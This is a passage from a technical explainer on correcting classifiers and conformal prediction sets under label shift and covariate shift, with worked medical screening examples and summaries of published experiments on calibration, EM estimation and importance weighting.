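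The method of computing the old class frequencies greatly affected results on photographs of the retina, which the model sorted into five grades of diabetic eye disease. Alexandari and colleagues raised the share of healthy eyes from 73% to 90% by resampling. With temperature scaling, the correction lowered accuracy by about 92 percentage points when they computed the old frequencies by counting labels, so the model was wrong on nearly every image. When they averaged the model's predictions instead, the correction raised accuracy by about 2 points. With bias-corrected scaling, it raised accuracy by almost 4 points with either method.

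### Experiments on calibration and EM

Alexandari and colleagues also measured how well each method estimated the class ratios after large simulated shifts. The table gives the mean squared error, multiplied by 1,000, for the largest samples they tried. The last column gives the error for the better of two methods based on the confusion matrix.

| Data | EM, uncalibrated | EM, temperature scaling | EM, bias-corrected | Matrix method, bias-corrected |
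|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 3.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.0 | 6.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,716 | 305 | 116 | 236 |
| Retina photographs | 57 | 53 | 10 | 14 |

Without calibration, the best matrix methods usually beat the EM algorithm. On CIFAR-10, their error was 0.9, compared with 8.0 for EM. With bias correction, EM did better in most tests, although a matrix method remained slightly better for mild shifts on CIFAR-100.

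Expected calibration error, the usual calibration measure, did not predict these gains well. On CIFAR-10, bias correction lowered it only from 1.00% to 0.92%, yet cut the error of the EM estimate by a factor of about 30. Expected calibration error measures only the chosen class's probability, whereas the EM algorithm uses the probabilities of all classes. Alexandari and colleagues found that the log-likelihood of held-out source labels predicted the gains better.

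These results are from 2020, and EM with bias correction has since become the standard baseline. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* proposes a method that processes inputs one at a time.

1. Rank the target inputs by confidence and accept the model's answers for the most confident ones. The share to accept is the lowest detection rate of any class in the source. Count the accepted answers by class.
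2. Take the other inputs from most to least confident. Correct each one's probabilities with the counts so far, then add its most likely class to the counts.
3. Use the final counts to correct every input, and count the most likely classes once more.

With bias-corrected scaling and a strong shift, this lowered the error, in the same units as the table, from 3.2 to 2.1 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.30 to 0.28 on MNIST. It still needed bias correction. With temperature scaling alone, its error on CIFAR-10 was 7.6, compared with 5.0 for a matrix method.

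The paper also found, contrary to Alexandari and colleagues, that counted labels can work better than averaged predictions. With temperature scaling on CIFAR-10, dividing by counted labels lowered EM's error from 9.5 to 2.5. But the choice made little difference in either paper with bias-corrected scaling, so it is safest to fit the class constants first.

The incremental method relies on an accurate classifier, because it counts each input's most likely class instead of averaging the probabilities. On the screening test, it would count the 26% of patients who test positive as ill, and its estimate would stay at 26%, as it does with the repeated counting described earlier. Its results on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the networks are accurate, are little evidence of how it would perform on harder tasks.

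Even with a good estimate of the class frequencies, the correction can lead to worse decisions. In the paper's most extreme shifts, correcting the probabilities raised accuracy slightly but significantly lowered the average detection rate across classes. This is because the correction makes a model choose rare classes less often. The corrected screening model, for example, never chooses illness, so its detection rate for illness falls from 80% to zero.

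### When the classes themselves look different

The correction can make even a well-calibrated model worse if the inputs that each class produces have changed. Suppose half of the new patients are ill, as before, but many have a milder form of the disease. The test now detects 60% of the ill instead of 80%, and is still positive for 20% of the healthy. The share of positive tests falls from 50% to 40%, and the EM algorithm wrongly estimates that the share of ill patients has fallen from 50% to 33%.

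| Probability of illness | Uncorrected | Corrected | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a positive test | 80% | 67% | 75% |
| After a negative test | 20% | 11% | 33% |

The correction makes both probabilities less accurate. The second error is more dangerous because a third of the patients who test negative are ill. Blurred scans that hide signs of disease would have the same effect.

A class that is absent from the source data causes a different error. Suppose a test is positive for 80% of patients with the original disease and 20% of healthy patients. After deployment, 10% of patients have the original disease, 20% have a new disease that also makes the test positive in 80% of cases, and the rest are healthy. Then 38% test positive, and the algorithm estimates that 30% have the original disease. The correction only reweights the old classes, so it cannot assign any probability to the new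 one.

Inputs and class frequencies can also change at the same time. Test-time adaptation methods adjust a model to new kinds of input while it runs. *Label Distribution Shift-Aware Prediction Refinement for Test-Time Adaptation* reports that these methods often perform significantly worse when class frequencies change as well.

### Evidence from medicine

The correction works well when class frequencies are the problem. In *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, Otabor, Hassan and colleagues (2026) tested a public model that predicts heart conditions from electrocardiograms. It gave 45,878 patients from another hospital an average 40% probability of aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, although only 5% had it. The model made similar errors on its own benchmark data, so the move to a new hospital had not caused them.

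Otabor and colleagues added the logarithm of each condition's training odds to the model's logit. This is the Bayes correction for a model whose probabilities assume that half of all patients have the condition. For a condition with a training frequency of 5%, the correction lowers a probability of 40% to about 3%. On the benchmark, the average gap between predicted and actual frequency across the model's 12 outputs fell from 25 percentage points to 1.4. The correction used published training frequencies and no local diagnoses.

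Adding a constant to every logit can't fix a model that exaggerates the differences in risk between patients. Otabor and colleagues measured this with the calibration slope, which is 1 for a calibrated model and lower when high predicted risks are too high and low ones are too low. For leakage of the pulmonary valve, the slope at the new hospital was 0.56, and the correction does not change it.

A more typical case is a prostate cancer model moved from one hospital to another. *Prediction of significant prostate cancer in biopsy-naïve men* describes a risk model from Heidelberg, where 46% of the men had significant cancer. The model overestimated risk at a London hospital, where 29% had it. The paper attributes the error mainly to this difference in cancer frequency and provides an adjusted model. Under label shift, a risk of 50% in Heidelberg corresponds to 32% in London.

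In *Assessing generalizability of a dengue classifier across multiple datasets*, Lu, Li and Evans (2025) trained models on five datasets in which between 16% and 61% of patients had dengue. The models used each patient's age, white blood cell count and platelet count. Adjusting for the difference in prevalence improved calibration in 20 of 28 pairings of training and test data, but not in the other eight.

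The study also contains evidence that the label-shift assumption did not hold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a random patient with dengue gets a higher score than a random patient without it. Because it compares one patient from each class, a change in class frequencies alone can't affect it. But it was between 0.74 and 0.89 on the datasets used for training and as low as 0.55 on others. Lu and colleagues found that the AUC rose when they matched the patients' age ranges, so differences in age explain part of the drop.

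Moving a diagnostic model between levels of care can have a similar effect. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* cites a model for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis (a blood clot, usually in the leg) that was less sensitive and less specific in primary care than in secondary care, where its developers collected their data. Correcting for prevalence alone would not have accounted for those changes.

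Ignoring a change in prevalence is not safe either. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) shows the consequences on a diverse set of medical imaging tasks and concludes that models need recalibration after such a shift. It also notes that decision thresholds tuned at the old prevalence may not suit the new one.

A small labelled sample is often the best remedy. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) adds one constant to every logit, chosen so that the average probability matches the share of positive cases in a labelled pilot group. The paper stresses that this method needs labels, and the outcome may take two years to become known. But a few labels may be enough. In the screening example, diagnosing 100 random patients would estimate a 10% prevalence to within about 6 percentage points. The label-free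 estimate from 1,000 source and 1,000 target patients had a margin of 7 points and relied on the assumption of label shift. A large disagreement between the two estimates would also show that something besides the class frequencies had changed.

### Too little data

Even when label shift holds and the model is calibrated, the correction can do harm if the target sample is small. Suppose the clinic sees 100 new patients, half of whom are ill, as in the source. Chance variation in the number of positive tests gives the estimated prevalence a 95% margin of error of about 16 percentage points. The correction could therefore move a calibrated probability of 80% to anywhere between 67% and 89%. Saerens and colleagues' test for a change in class frequencies prevents most such mistakes, but it may miss real changes when the sample is small.

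More unlabelled data reduces only part of the error. Garg and colleagues bound the error of the estimated ratios by the sum of two terms. One shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of target inputs, and the other is proportional to the source calibration error and does not depend on $m$. Both terms grow as the classes become harder to tell apart. If a model confuses two classes almost completely, a tiny error in its probabilities can move a large share of cases from one class to the other.

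Rare classes are a particular problem because their old frequency, the denominator of the ratio, is small. Estimating a class's source frequency at 0.5% when it is really 1% doubles the ratio. A calibration set of 1,000 cases also contains only about ten examples of that class from which to learn how the model treats it.

One remedy is to penalise ratios that are far from 1 unless the data strongly support them. Regularised Learning under Label Shifts (RLLS) adds such a penalty to matrix inversion. In the retina experiment with 90% healthy eyes and samples of 500 images, Alexandari and colleagues found that this lowered the mean squared error from 0.32 to 0.05. However, the penalty pulls ratios towards 1 even when the shift is large and real, which introduces a different error. Another option is to merge classes that the model can't distinguish, if the distinction doesn't affect decisions.

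*LaSCal* (Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, 2024) reports a case where the correction failed even though the researchers had created the label shift by resampling. They used wildlife-camera photographs of 20 animal species and added up the calibration errors for all species. For one large network, EM with bias-corrected scaling raised the total from 17.9 to 24.8. Across four networks, the average total barely changed, from 19.4 to 19.3. On Amazon product reviews, which have five classes, the same method lowered the average from 19.2 to 3.1. The paper names poorly represented classes as a cause of unreliable ratios, which probably explains the difference.

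### Frequencies that keep moving

The methods so far assume a fixed target population, but during an outbreak the share of ill patients can change every day. Researchers call this online label shift. Using more days of recent cases makes an estimate of that share less noisy but more out of date. Suppose the clinic tests 100 patients a day and the share who are ill starts around 10% and rises by one percentage point a day.

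| Patients used for the estimate | Error from delay | Standard error from sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 0 points | 7 points |
| Last 5 days' | 2 points | 3 points |
| Last 30 days' | 14.5 points | 1 point |

A window of about five days is best here, but the right length depends on how fast the class frequencies change, which the clinic doesn't know in advance. The same problem arises when engineers keep training a model on new inputs. Park, Joe and colleagues (2025) note in *ASAP* that a low learning rate, which keeps updates small, slows adaptation, while a high one makes it unstable. Their method changes the rate as the class frequencies shift.

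Faster updating does not correct poor calibration. *Calibration-Aware Online Adaptation under Label Shift* (Jeong, An and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate calibrated classifier to estimate the current frequencies and applies them to the deployed model. The paper shows that one part of the resulting error vanishes over time and another depends on how good the calibration is. In the overconfident screening example, the second part is the gap between 20% and 10%, which would remain even after years of data.

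Jeong and colleagues also describe a trade-off in how finely to divide the model's outputs for calibration. Using many narrow groups preserves more information about each case but leaves fewer labelled source examples for calibrating each group. Their calibration method aims to balance the two.

### Checking calibration without labels

If label shift holds, one can estimate the calibration error in the target without any target labels. Popordanoska and colleagues do this separately for each class. They sort cases into bins by the probability the model gives to class $c$, and estimate the share of target cases in bin $b$ that belong to that class as

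$$\hat w_c\,\frac{s_{c,b}}{t_b}.$$

Here $s_{c,b}$ is the share of all source cases that belong to class $c$ and fall in bin $b$, $t_b$ is the share of target cases in that bin, and $\hat w_c$ is the estimated class ratio. The calibration error is the average gap between this estimate and the model's probability.

For the original screening model, the ratio for illness is 0.2, 40% of source patients are ill and test positive, and 26% of target patients test positive. The estimated share of positive target patients who are ill is therefore 0.2 × 0.4 / 0.26, or 31%, while the model gives 80%. For negative patients, the estimate is 3% and the model gives 20%. The average gap is 26 percentage points, even though the expected calibration error based on the chosen class is zero.

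The check can also detect poor source calibration if the ratios come from a method that doesn't depend on that calibration. For the overconfident model, matrix inversion still gives a ratio of 0.2, so the check still estimates 31% for positive patients. This shows that the EM-corrected probability of 69% is wrong.

Popordanoska and colleagues tested the estimator on images of lymph-node tissue, some containing tumours. The estimated error stayed close to the true error even when they shifted the ratio of healthy to tumour images from 5:1 in the source data to as far as 1:4 in the target data. With only 1,000 images, the estimate was too high, and they suggest that about 4,000 may be necessary.

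Their calibration method, LaSCal, chooses the temperature that minimises this estimated error. It lowered the average total on the wildlife photographs from 19.4 to 14.7, and on an uneven version of CIFAR-100 from 70.5 to 5.9. The second result may be less impressive than it looks, because LaSCal chose unusually high temperatures there. High temperatures push every class's probability towards 1%, and each class did make up 1% of the target. Such probabilities are nearly calibrated but give little information about any particular image.

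A single temperature also can't correct every effect of label shift. In the screening example, the 80% and the 20% are both too high, but a temperature can only move them by equal amounts in opposite directions. If LaSCal minimised the squared gaps, the best temperature would be exactly 1, and the model would keep giving positive patients an 80% chance of illness.

Popordanoska and colleagues also tested LaSCal on data from new camera locations and new reviewers, where the inputs had changed along with the class frequencies. It still gave lower calibration errors than the old source temperature for all eight models, so it can tolerate some departures from label shift. But it can't detect them, because it assumes label shift both when estimating the class ratio and when using source cases to represent target cases.

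If covariate shift instead caused the fall in positive tests in the screening data, 80% of positive patients are still ill and the original model needs no correction. But the check would estimate that model's calibration error at 26 points. The label-shift correction gives positive patients a 31% chance of illness. The check would estimate the corrected model's calibration error at zero, when the true error is 26 points.

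## How can prediction sets stay valid when only the mix of inputs has changed?

Conformal prediction sets can contain the true label less often than intended after covariate shift, even if the model's probabilities are still correct, because the sets' threshold depends on how common each kind of input was in the calibration data. Suppose 90% of a hospital's calibration scans are sharp and 10% are blurred. With the chosen threshold, the sets contain the true label for 95% of the sharp scans and 45% of the blurred ones, so coverage is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%. At a second hospital where half the scans are blurred, the same threshold gives only 70% coverage.

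As under label shift, the remedy is to weight the calibration examples before setting the threshold, but the weights now depend on the input. The share of blurred scans has risen from 10% to 50%, so each blurred calibration scan gets an importance weight of 5 (0.5/0.1), and each sharp one gets about 0.56 (0.5/0.9).

### The weighted threshold

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into an exact method, weighted conformal prediction. The method needs a trained model, a nonconformity score, $n$ labelled calibration examples from the source, and the weight $w(x)=p_t(x)/p_s(x)$ for any input $x$.

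1. Compute the score $s_i$ of the true label for every calibration example.
2. For a new input $x$, turn all the weights, including its own, into shares that add up to 1:

$$p_i(x)=\frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}w(x_j)+w(x)}, \qquad p_{n+1}(x)=\frac{w(x)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}w(x_j)+w(x)}$$

3. Place each calibration example's share at its score. The new case's score is unknown, so place its share at infinity.
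4. Find the lowest score at which the accumulated shares reach $1-\alpha$:

$$\hat q(x)=\min\Bigl\{t:\ \sum_{i:\,s_i\le t}p_i(x)\ \ge\ 1-\alpha\Bigr\}$$

5. Put into the set every label whose score is at most $\hat q(x)$. If no score satisfies the condition in step 4, the threshold is infinite and the set contains every label.

The table applies these steps to nine calibration examples with scores from 1 to 9 and an intended coverage of 80%.

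| Weight of scores 1 to 6 | Weight of scores 7 to 9 | Weight of new input | Total weight | 80% of total | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 each | 1 each | 1 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 each | 3 each | 3 | 18 | 14.4 | 9 |
| 1 each | 3 each | 6 | 21 | 16.8 | Infinite |

The first row is ordinary conformal prediction. In the second row, the examples with scores up to 8 have a combined weight of 12, which is too little. Adding the ninth example brings the weight to 15, which is enough. In the third row, 15 is too little, so the threshold is infinite.

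The new case's share of the weight, which is placed at an infinite score, is a small but necessary safety margin. Pournaderi (2026), in *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift*, shows this with ten equally weighted examples and an intended coverage of 90%. Without the new case's share, the threshold is the ninth-lowest score and coverage is only 9/11, or 82%. Including it raises the threshold to the highest of the ten scores and coverage to 10/11, or 91%.

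Each input has one threshold that applies to all its candidate labels, unlike under label shift, but the threshold can differ between inputs. Only the relative weights matter, because multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change the threshold.

The weights can sometimes be calculated from a simple statistic. Suppose the share of women among a clinic's patients rises from 50% to 80%, but patients of each sex are otherwise similar to those seen before. Each woman then gets a weight of 1.6 (80/50) and each man a weight of 0.4 (20/50), however complicated their scans are. Tibshirani and colleagues suggest this shortcut for any shift that comes from a change in a few simple characteristics.

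### The theorem and its proof

Suppose the calibration examples are independent draws from the source and the new case is an independent draw from the target. If covariate shift and overlap hold and the weights are exact, then

$$\Pr\bigl(Y_{n+1}\in C(X_{n+1})\bigr)\ \ge\ 1-\alpha,$$

where $C(X_{n+1})$ is the prediction set for the new input. This holds for any model, any score and any number of calibration examples.

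To see why, suppose the calibration examples and the new case, with its true label, are shuffled into one pile. Without a shift, every example in the pile is equally likely to be the new case. Under covariate shift, an example is more likely to be the new case if its kind of input has become more common. Suppose the pile holds one sharp scan and one blurred scan, with the calibration scan from the first hospital above and the new case from the second. The probability that the calibration scan is sharp and the new one blurred is 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45. The probability that the calibration scan is blurred and the new one sharp is 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.05. The blurred scan is therefore the new case with probability 0.45/0.50, or 90%, which equals its share of the total weight, 5/5.56.

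The general argument is the same. If example $i$ is the new case, the probability density of the whole pile is

$$p_t(x_i)\,p(y_i\mid x_i)\prod_{j\ne i}p_s(x_j)\,p(y_j\mid x_j)\;=\;w(x_i)\prod_{j=1}^{n+1}p_s(x_j)\,p(y_j\mid x_j).$$

The product on the right is the same whichever example is the new one, so only the factor $w(x_i)$ varies. The probability that example $i$ is the new one is therefore its weight divided by the total weight, which is its share in step 2.

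The new case's score is thus a random draw from all $n+1$ scores, with these shares as the probabilities. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, it is no higher than the score at which the shares, added from the lowest score up, reach $1-\alpha$. That threshold depends on the new case's own score, which is unknown. Setting the unknown score to infinity can only raise the threshold, so the guarantee still holds.

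Tibshirani and colleagues call the underlying property weighted exchangeability. The joint density is a product of one weight function per example and a factor that doesn't depend on the order of the examples. Ordinary exchangeability is the case where every weight function equals 1. Angelopoulos and colleagues use the same argument to prove the guarantee for label shift, with weights $w(y)$, and for any other shift with known weights $w(x,y)$. They note that covariate shift and label shift are the main cases where one can estimate the weights, because each weight then depends only on the input or only on the label.

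The theorem guarantees a minimum coverage but gives no useful upper limit. In ordinary conformal prediction without tied scores, coverage is at most $1-\alpha+1/(n+1)$. Tibshirani and colleagues explain that no such limit seems possible here without further conditions on the weights, because a single example can hold a large share of the total weight. Coverage well above the target usually means the sets are larger than necessary.

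### Sets that contain every label

According to *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026), the threshold is infinite exactly when the calibration examples make up less than $1-\alpha$ of the total weight, which includes the new input's weight. For 90% coverage, this happens when the new input's weight is more than one ninth of the calibration total. With 1,000 calibration examples of average weight 1, that limit is about 111. An input above the limit is so much more common in the target data than in the source data that the old labels can't support a useful prediction set.

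A set that contains every label rules nothing out, so an operator can treat it as abstention and pass the case to a person. This can happen when the threshold is infinite, or when it is finite but every label is plausible under the model. Recording which occurred is useful because labelling more examples of that kind could help if the threshold was infinite, whereas the scan itself may be ambiguous if it was finite.

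*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested methods on seven engineering datasets with an intended coverage of 95%, and counted infinite intervals as abstentions. Under the hardest shifts, the 11 methods that always gave a finite interval had average coverage between 40% and 75%. The weighted method stayed close to 95% on the cases it answered but abstained on 85% of cases.

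In five of the datasets, the model had to extrapolate, for example to concrete older than any specimen in the source. Abstaining is the right response there because the source has no comparable inputs, and the weighted method abstained on 98% of cases. In the other two datasets, the relation between inputs and outcomes had changed, as when jet engines developed a new type of fault. Weights based on inputs can't reveal such a change, and the inputs still looked familiar. The reported averages imply that the method abstained on only about half of these cases.

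A small calibration set makes abstention more likely even when the shift is moderate. The yacht dataset left about 31 calibration examples, so at 95% coverage any input with more than 1.6 times the average calibration weight got an infinite interval. Lawal and colleagues found that using exact weights instead of estimated ones did not reduce abstention.

The answers that remain can still be unreliable. The few intervals that the method gave for old concrete contained the true strength only 67% of the time. An estimated weight can be finite where the true one is infinite, so the method sometimes answers when it should abstain. Even with exact weights, the guarantee counts each abstention as a success, because abstaining means returning a set that contains every label. A method that abstained on 85% of cases could reach 95% coverage overall while covering only two thirds of the cases it answered.

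### The airfoil experiment

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 NASA measurements of the noise made by airfoils (wing-shaped sections). The task was to predict the sound level from five features, such as frequency and air speed. They repeated the following procedure 5,000 times.

1. Split the data at random. Use a quarter to fit a linear model, a quarter for calibration and half for testing.
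2. Create a shifted test set by resampling the test half, choosing each measurement with probability proportional to $\exp(-x_1+x_5)$. This favours low frequencies ($x_1$) and high values of a measure of the air layer along the surface ($x_5$).
3. Build intervals with an intended coverage of 90% and count how many contain the true sound level.

| Test data | Weights | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
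| Not shifted | None | 90.2% |
| Shifted | None | 82.2% |
| Shifted | True | 90.8% |
| Shifted | Estimated by logistic regression | 91.0% |
| Shifted | Estimated by random forest | 91.0% |

To estimate the weights, Tibshirani and colleagues trained a classifier, either logistic regression or a random forest, to tell calibration inputs from shifted ones. If the classifier estimates that an input $x$ has probability $\hat p(x)$ of being shifted, its weight is $\hat p(x)/(1-\hat p(x))$, up to a constant factor. Both classifiers gave the same average coverage, but the intervals based on random forests varied more in length and were sometimes much longer. When there was no shift, weights from logistic regression gave almost the same results as using no weights.

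The experiment's conditions were favourable because resampling guarantees covariate shift, there were only five features, and the true weights have exactly the form that logistic regression assumes. The results confirm that the correction works when its assumptions hold, but errors in the weights can be much more serious with images or text.

*Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2024) reuses the airfoil data to test an extension that gives a whole probability distribution for the outcome instead of one interval. A user can read from it the probability that the noise exceeds any chosen limit. The paper's simulations indicate that these distributions are calibrated under covariate shift, but the researchers leave the proof for future work.

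### Effective sample size

Although the true weights restored average coverage in the airfoil experiment, coverage varied more from one split to another than it did without a shift. A few heavily weighted examples can dominate the threshold, and chance then has more influence on it. A common rule of thumb for the number of equally weighted examples that would be as informative is the effective sample size:

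$$\hat n=\frac{\bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{n}w(x_i)\bigr)^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}w(x_i)^2}$$

Suppose 95 calibration examples have weight 1 and five have weight 50. The weights add up to 345 and their squares to 12,595, so the effective sample size is 345²/12,595, or about 9.5. The five heavy examples hold 72% of the weight, so the threshold depends mostly on their scores. In the two-hospital example, the 1,000 calibration scans have an effective sample size of 360.

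Tibshirani and colleagues checked whether this explains the extra spread by running ordinary conformal prediction on unshifted data, using only $\hat n$ of the calibration examples. The spread of coverage closely matched that of the weighted method.

A small effective sample makes any single threshold unreliable, even when coverage averaged over all calibration sets is the intended 90%. With 100 equally weighted examples, about one calibration set in 20 gives a threshold whose actual coverage is below 85%. With nine examples, one in 20 gives a threshold whose coverage is below about 72%.

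A very large weight need not reduce the effective sample size much if it applies to few cases. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) gives the example of a subgroup that makes up 0.05% of the source and 1% of the target. Its members have a weight of about 21, but the effective sample size is still about five sixths of the full number, or roughly 16,700 for 20,000 calibration examples.

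However, the rule of thumb does not account for the scores. If the intended coverage is 95% and the 5% of cases the sets miss include the whole subgroup, the 20,000 examples are only about as informative as 4,000, according to Pournaderi's formula for the variance of coverage. An operator should therefore check whether the heavily weighted calibration examples also have high scores.

### What the guarantee averages over

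The 90% coverage is an average over all possible calibration sets and all inputs that might arrive from the target distribution. It applies only to that target, so if the mix of inputs changes again, the weights have to change too. Coverage at every individual input would protect against all covariate shifts at once, as Angelopoulos and colleagues note, but it is much harder to achieve.

The guarantee therefore does not apply to a particular patient. In the two-hospital example, the corrected threshold might cover 99% of sharp scans and 81% of blurred ones, which averages 90%. A patient with a blurred scan would then have less protection than the stated 90%. Tibshirani and colleagues cite proofs that, when inputs vary continuously, any method that guarantees coverage at every individual input for all possible distributions must give intervals of infinite average length.

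A partial remedy is to make patients like a particular one the target population, by weighting each calibration example by its similarity to that patient. The guarantee then holds on average over similar patients, but fewer examples carry substantial weight, and each new patient needs a new calculation. *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) proposes weights that keep average coverage under covariate shift and are also meant to reduce gaps in coverage at individual inputs.

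Nor does the guarantee apply to each class, so the sets can still miss most cases of a rare disease.

*Finite-Sample Optimal Conformal Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (2026) points out that the coverage guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, not for each one. A hospital usually collects a single calibration set and uses it for months, so its coverage can stay below the intended level for the whole period. Pournaderi, in his paper on sharp coverage bounds, simulated a simplified version of the method that leaves out the new case's weight and so has one threshold for all inputs. With 2,000 calibration examples and an intended coverage of 95%, actual coverage fell short for about half of the calibration sets. Most shortfalls were small, because the standard deviation of coverage was at most about one percentage point. Large shortfalls are more likely when the effective sample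 is small, and *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (2024) reports that weighting makes extreme values of coverage more common.

To protect a single deployed threshold, one can aim for a higher coverage than necessary. If the weights are exact, average 1 over the source and never exceed $B$, Pournaderi proves that aiming for $1-\alpha+\gamma$ leaves a chance of at most

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{2n\gamma^2}{B^2}\right)$$

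that actual coverage is below $1-\alpha$. With 2,000 calibration examples and weights of at most 2, aiming for 95.5% ensures at least 90% coverage for 95% of calibration sets.

Using this bound makes the intervals wider. Pournaderi tested a sharper version on four real datasets with simulated shifts, again requiring 90% coverage for 95% of calibration sets. The typical interval became 6% to 42% wider when the largest weight was 4, and 9% to 78% wider under stronger shifts.

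## What goes wrong when importance weights have to be estimated?

Weighted conformal prediction guarantees coverage only when the importance weights are exact. In practice, engineers usually have to estimate them from unlabelled source and target inputs.

### Learning weights from a classifier

The usual method is the one from the airfoil experiment, a classifier that tells the two sets apart. If it gives an input $x$ the probability $\eta(x)$ of coming from the target, the estimated weight, with the constant factor included, is

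$$\hat w(x)=\frac{n_s}{n_t}\cdot\frac{\eta(x)}{1-\eta(x)},$$

where $n_s$ and $n_t$ are the numbers of source and target inputs in its training data. Take the two hospitals from the previous section, where 10% of scans are blurred at the first and 50% at the second. With 1,000 scans from each, the blurred ones consist of 100 source scans and 500 target scans. A good classifier therefore gives a blurred scan a probability of 500/600, or 0.83, and the formula turns this into the correct weight of 5.

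When the probability is close to 1, the formula turns small errors in the probability into large errors in the weight. For example, raising the probability from 0.99 to 0.999 raises the weight from 99 to 999. The classifier therefore has to be well calibrated, which deep networks often are not.

### Why the weights collapse

*KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) explains that classifier weights become extreme when the target contains inputs that the source barely covers. Suppose a classifier separates equally large source and target sets almost perfectly. Of 1,000 calibration examples, it gives 990 a probability of 0.001 of coming from the target, and ten a probability of 0.9. Those ten examples hold 99% of the weight, so they alone determine the threshold. With an intended coverage of 90%, any target input with a probability above 0.91 gets a prediction set that contains every label.

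Near-perfect separation is common when inputs have many dimensions, because small differences add up. Suppose an input has 100 independent, normally distributed features, each averaging 0.3 standard deviations higher in the target data. The best possible classifier can correctly tell calibration inputs from target inputs 56% of the time using one feature and 93% of the time using all 100. If only one feature had shifted, 10,000 weighted calibration examples would be as informative as about 9,100 unweighted ones. With all 100 shifted, they are only as informative as about one.

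Exact weights would not solve this. *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* reports a simulation with 500 calibration examples in which 38% of target inputs got infinite prediction sets even though the weights were known. The paper also proves that every rule for setting a threshold on a fixed score suffers from the loss of effective examples on at least one problem.

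Thin overlap causes problems even when the two populations are nearly identical. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (Wang and Goel, 2026) gives an example. In a version with specific numbers, 1% of target inputs come from a small region that holds only one in a million source inputs, and the populations otherwise agree. Ignoring the shift would lower coverage by at most one percentage point, but the exact weight in that region is about 10,000. If one input from the region lands in a calibration set of 1,000, it holds 91% of the weight, and its score becomes the threshold for most new inputs. If that score is low, the prediction sets will miss most of the true labels. Estimated weights can be even larger, because the classifier's training data may include target inputs from the region but no source inputs from it.

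Estimated weights can also fail by being too equal. Lou and Luo (2026), in *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction*, resampled photographs of clothing so that the target data contained more images that were difficult for the model. They trained a simple classifier on the model's ten class probabilities to estimate the weights. This classifier could not represent the shift, so its weights were too close to 1. The effective sample size stayed near 80% of the calibration set, and no check for poor overlap detected a problem. Their method missed its coverage target for 28% of calibration sets, when it should have missed it for only 5%. Adding three summaries of the model's uncertainty, such as its top probability, to the classifier's inputs reduced this to 6.5%, about the same as with exact weights.

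### How weight errors reduce coverage

Lei and Candès (2021) bounded the average loss of coverage by half the average weight error. As Pournaderi restates the result, if both sets of weights average 1 over the source, then

$$\text{coverage}\ \ge\ 1-\alpha-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_s\bigl|\hat w(x)-w(x)\bigr|,$$

where $\mathbb{E}_s$ is the average over source inputs. Suppose the classifier gives blurred scans a weight of 3 instead of 5 and sharp scans 0.78 instead of 0.56. These weights describe a hospital where 30% of scans are blurred, although the true share is 50%. The average weight error is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.22, or 0.4, so coverage can fall by at most 20 percentage points.

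The actual loss is usually smaller, because a weight error lowers coverage only if it is related to the scores. For example, if the resulting threshold covers 96% of sharp scans and 76% of blurred ones, coverage is 90% for the mix implied by the weights and 86% for the true mix, a loss of 4 points instead of 20. If the threshold covered both kinds of scan equally well, the same weight error would not lower coverage.

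Pournaderi proves a sharper bound that depends only on the part of the weight error that remains after averaging over examples with the same score. A simulation in the same September 2026 study shows how large the difference can be. The inputs had five features, the shift affected one of them, and the intended coverage was 90%. Pournaderi estimated the weights in several ways and tested each estimate on 500 calibration sets of 2,000 examples each.

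| Method for estimating weights | Inputs from each population | Largest loss the weight error allows | Largest error in the share of scores below any threshold | Calibration sets with coverage below 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 250 | 5.8 points | 0.3 points | 49% |
| Logistic regression | 1,000 | 5.8 points | 0.2 points | 45% |
| Logistic regression | 4,000 | 2.0 points | 0.5 points | 57% |
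| Kernel density estimate | 1,000 | 18.9 points | 0.3 points | 52% |

The kernel density estimate, which models how densely each population's inputs fill the space, had by far the largest weight errors. These errors did almost no harm to coverage because most of them involved features that did not affect the scores. The differences between the errors in the fourth column are close to the simulation's margin of error.

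### Coverage of the deployed threshold

With the plain weighted threshold, coverage fell below the target for about half of all calibration sets (last column of the table), even though median coverage was 0.90. Estimating the weights did not cause this, since exact weights give much the same result, as the previous section described. Pournaderi found a similar share, 53%, even with no shift.

A hospital can guard against a single threshold covering too little by aiming for higher coverage, but the margin it needs depends on the largest weight, which it now has to estimate. In Pournaderi's simulation, the largest true weight was about 4. Logistic regression gave estimates of 4.5 to 6.5, which required margins of 4.5 to 5.7 percentage points. Kernel density estimation, whose weights had barely affected average coverage, gave an estimate of 36, which required a margin of 20 points. That raised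 the 90% target above 100%, so the only set that could guarantee a single threshold's coverage contained every possible value and was useless.

### When the usual rate of convergence holds

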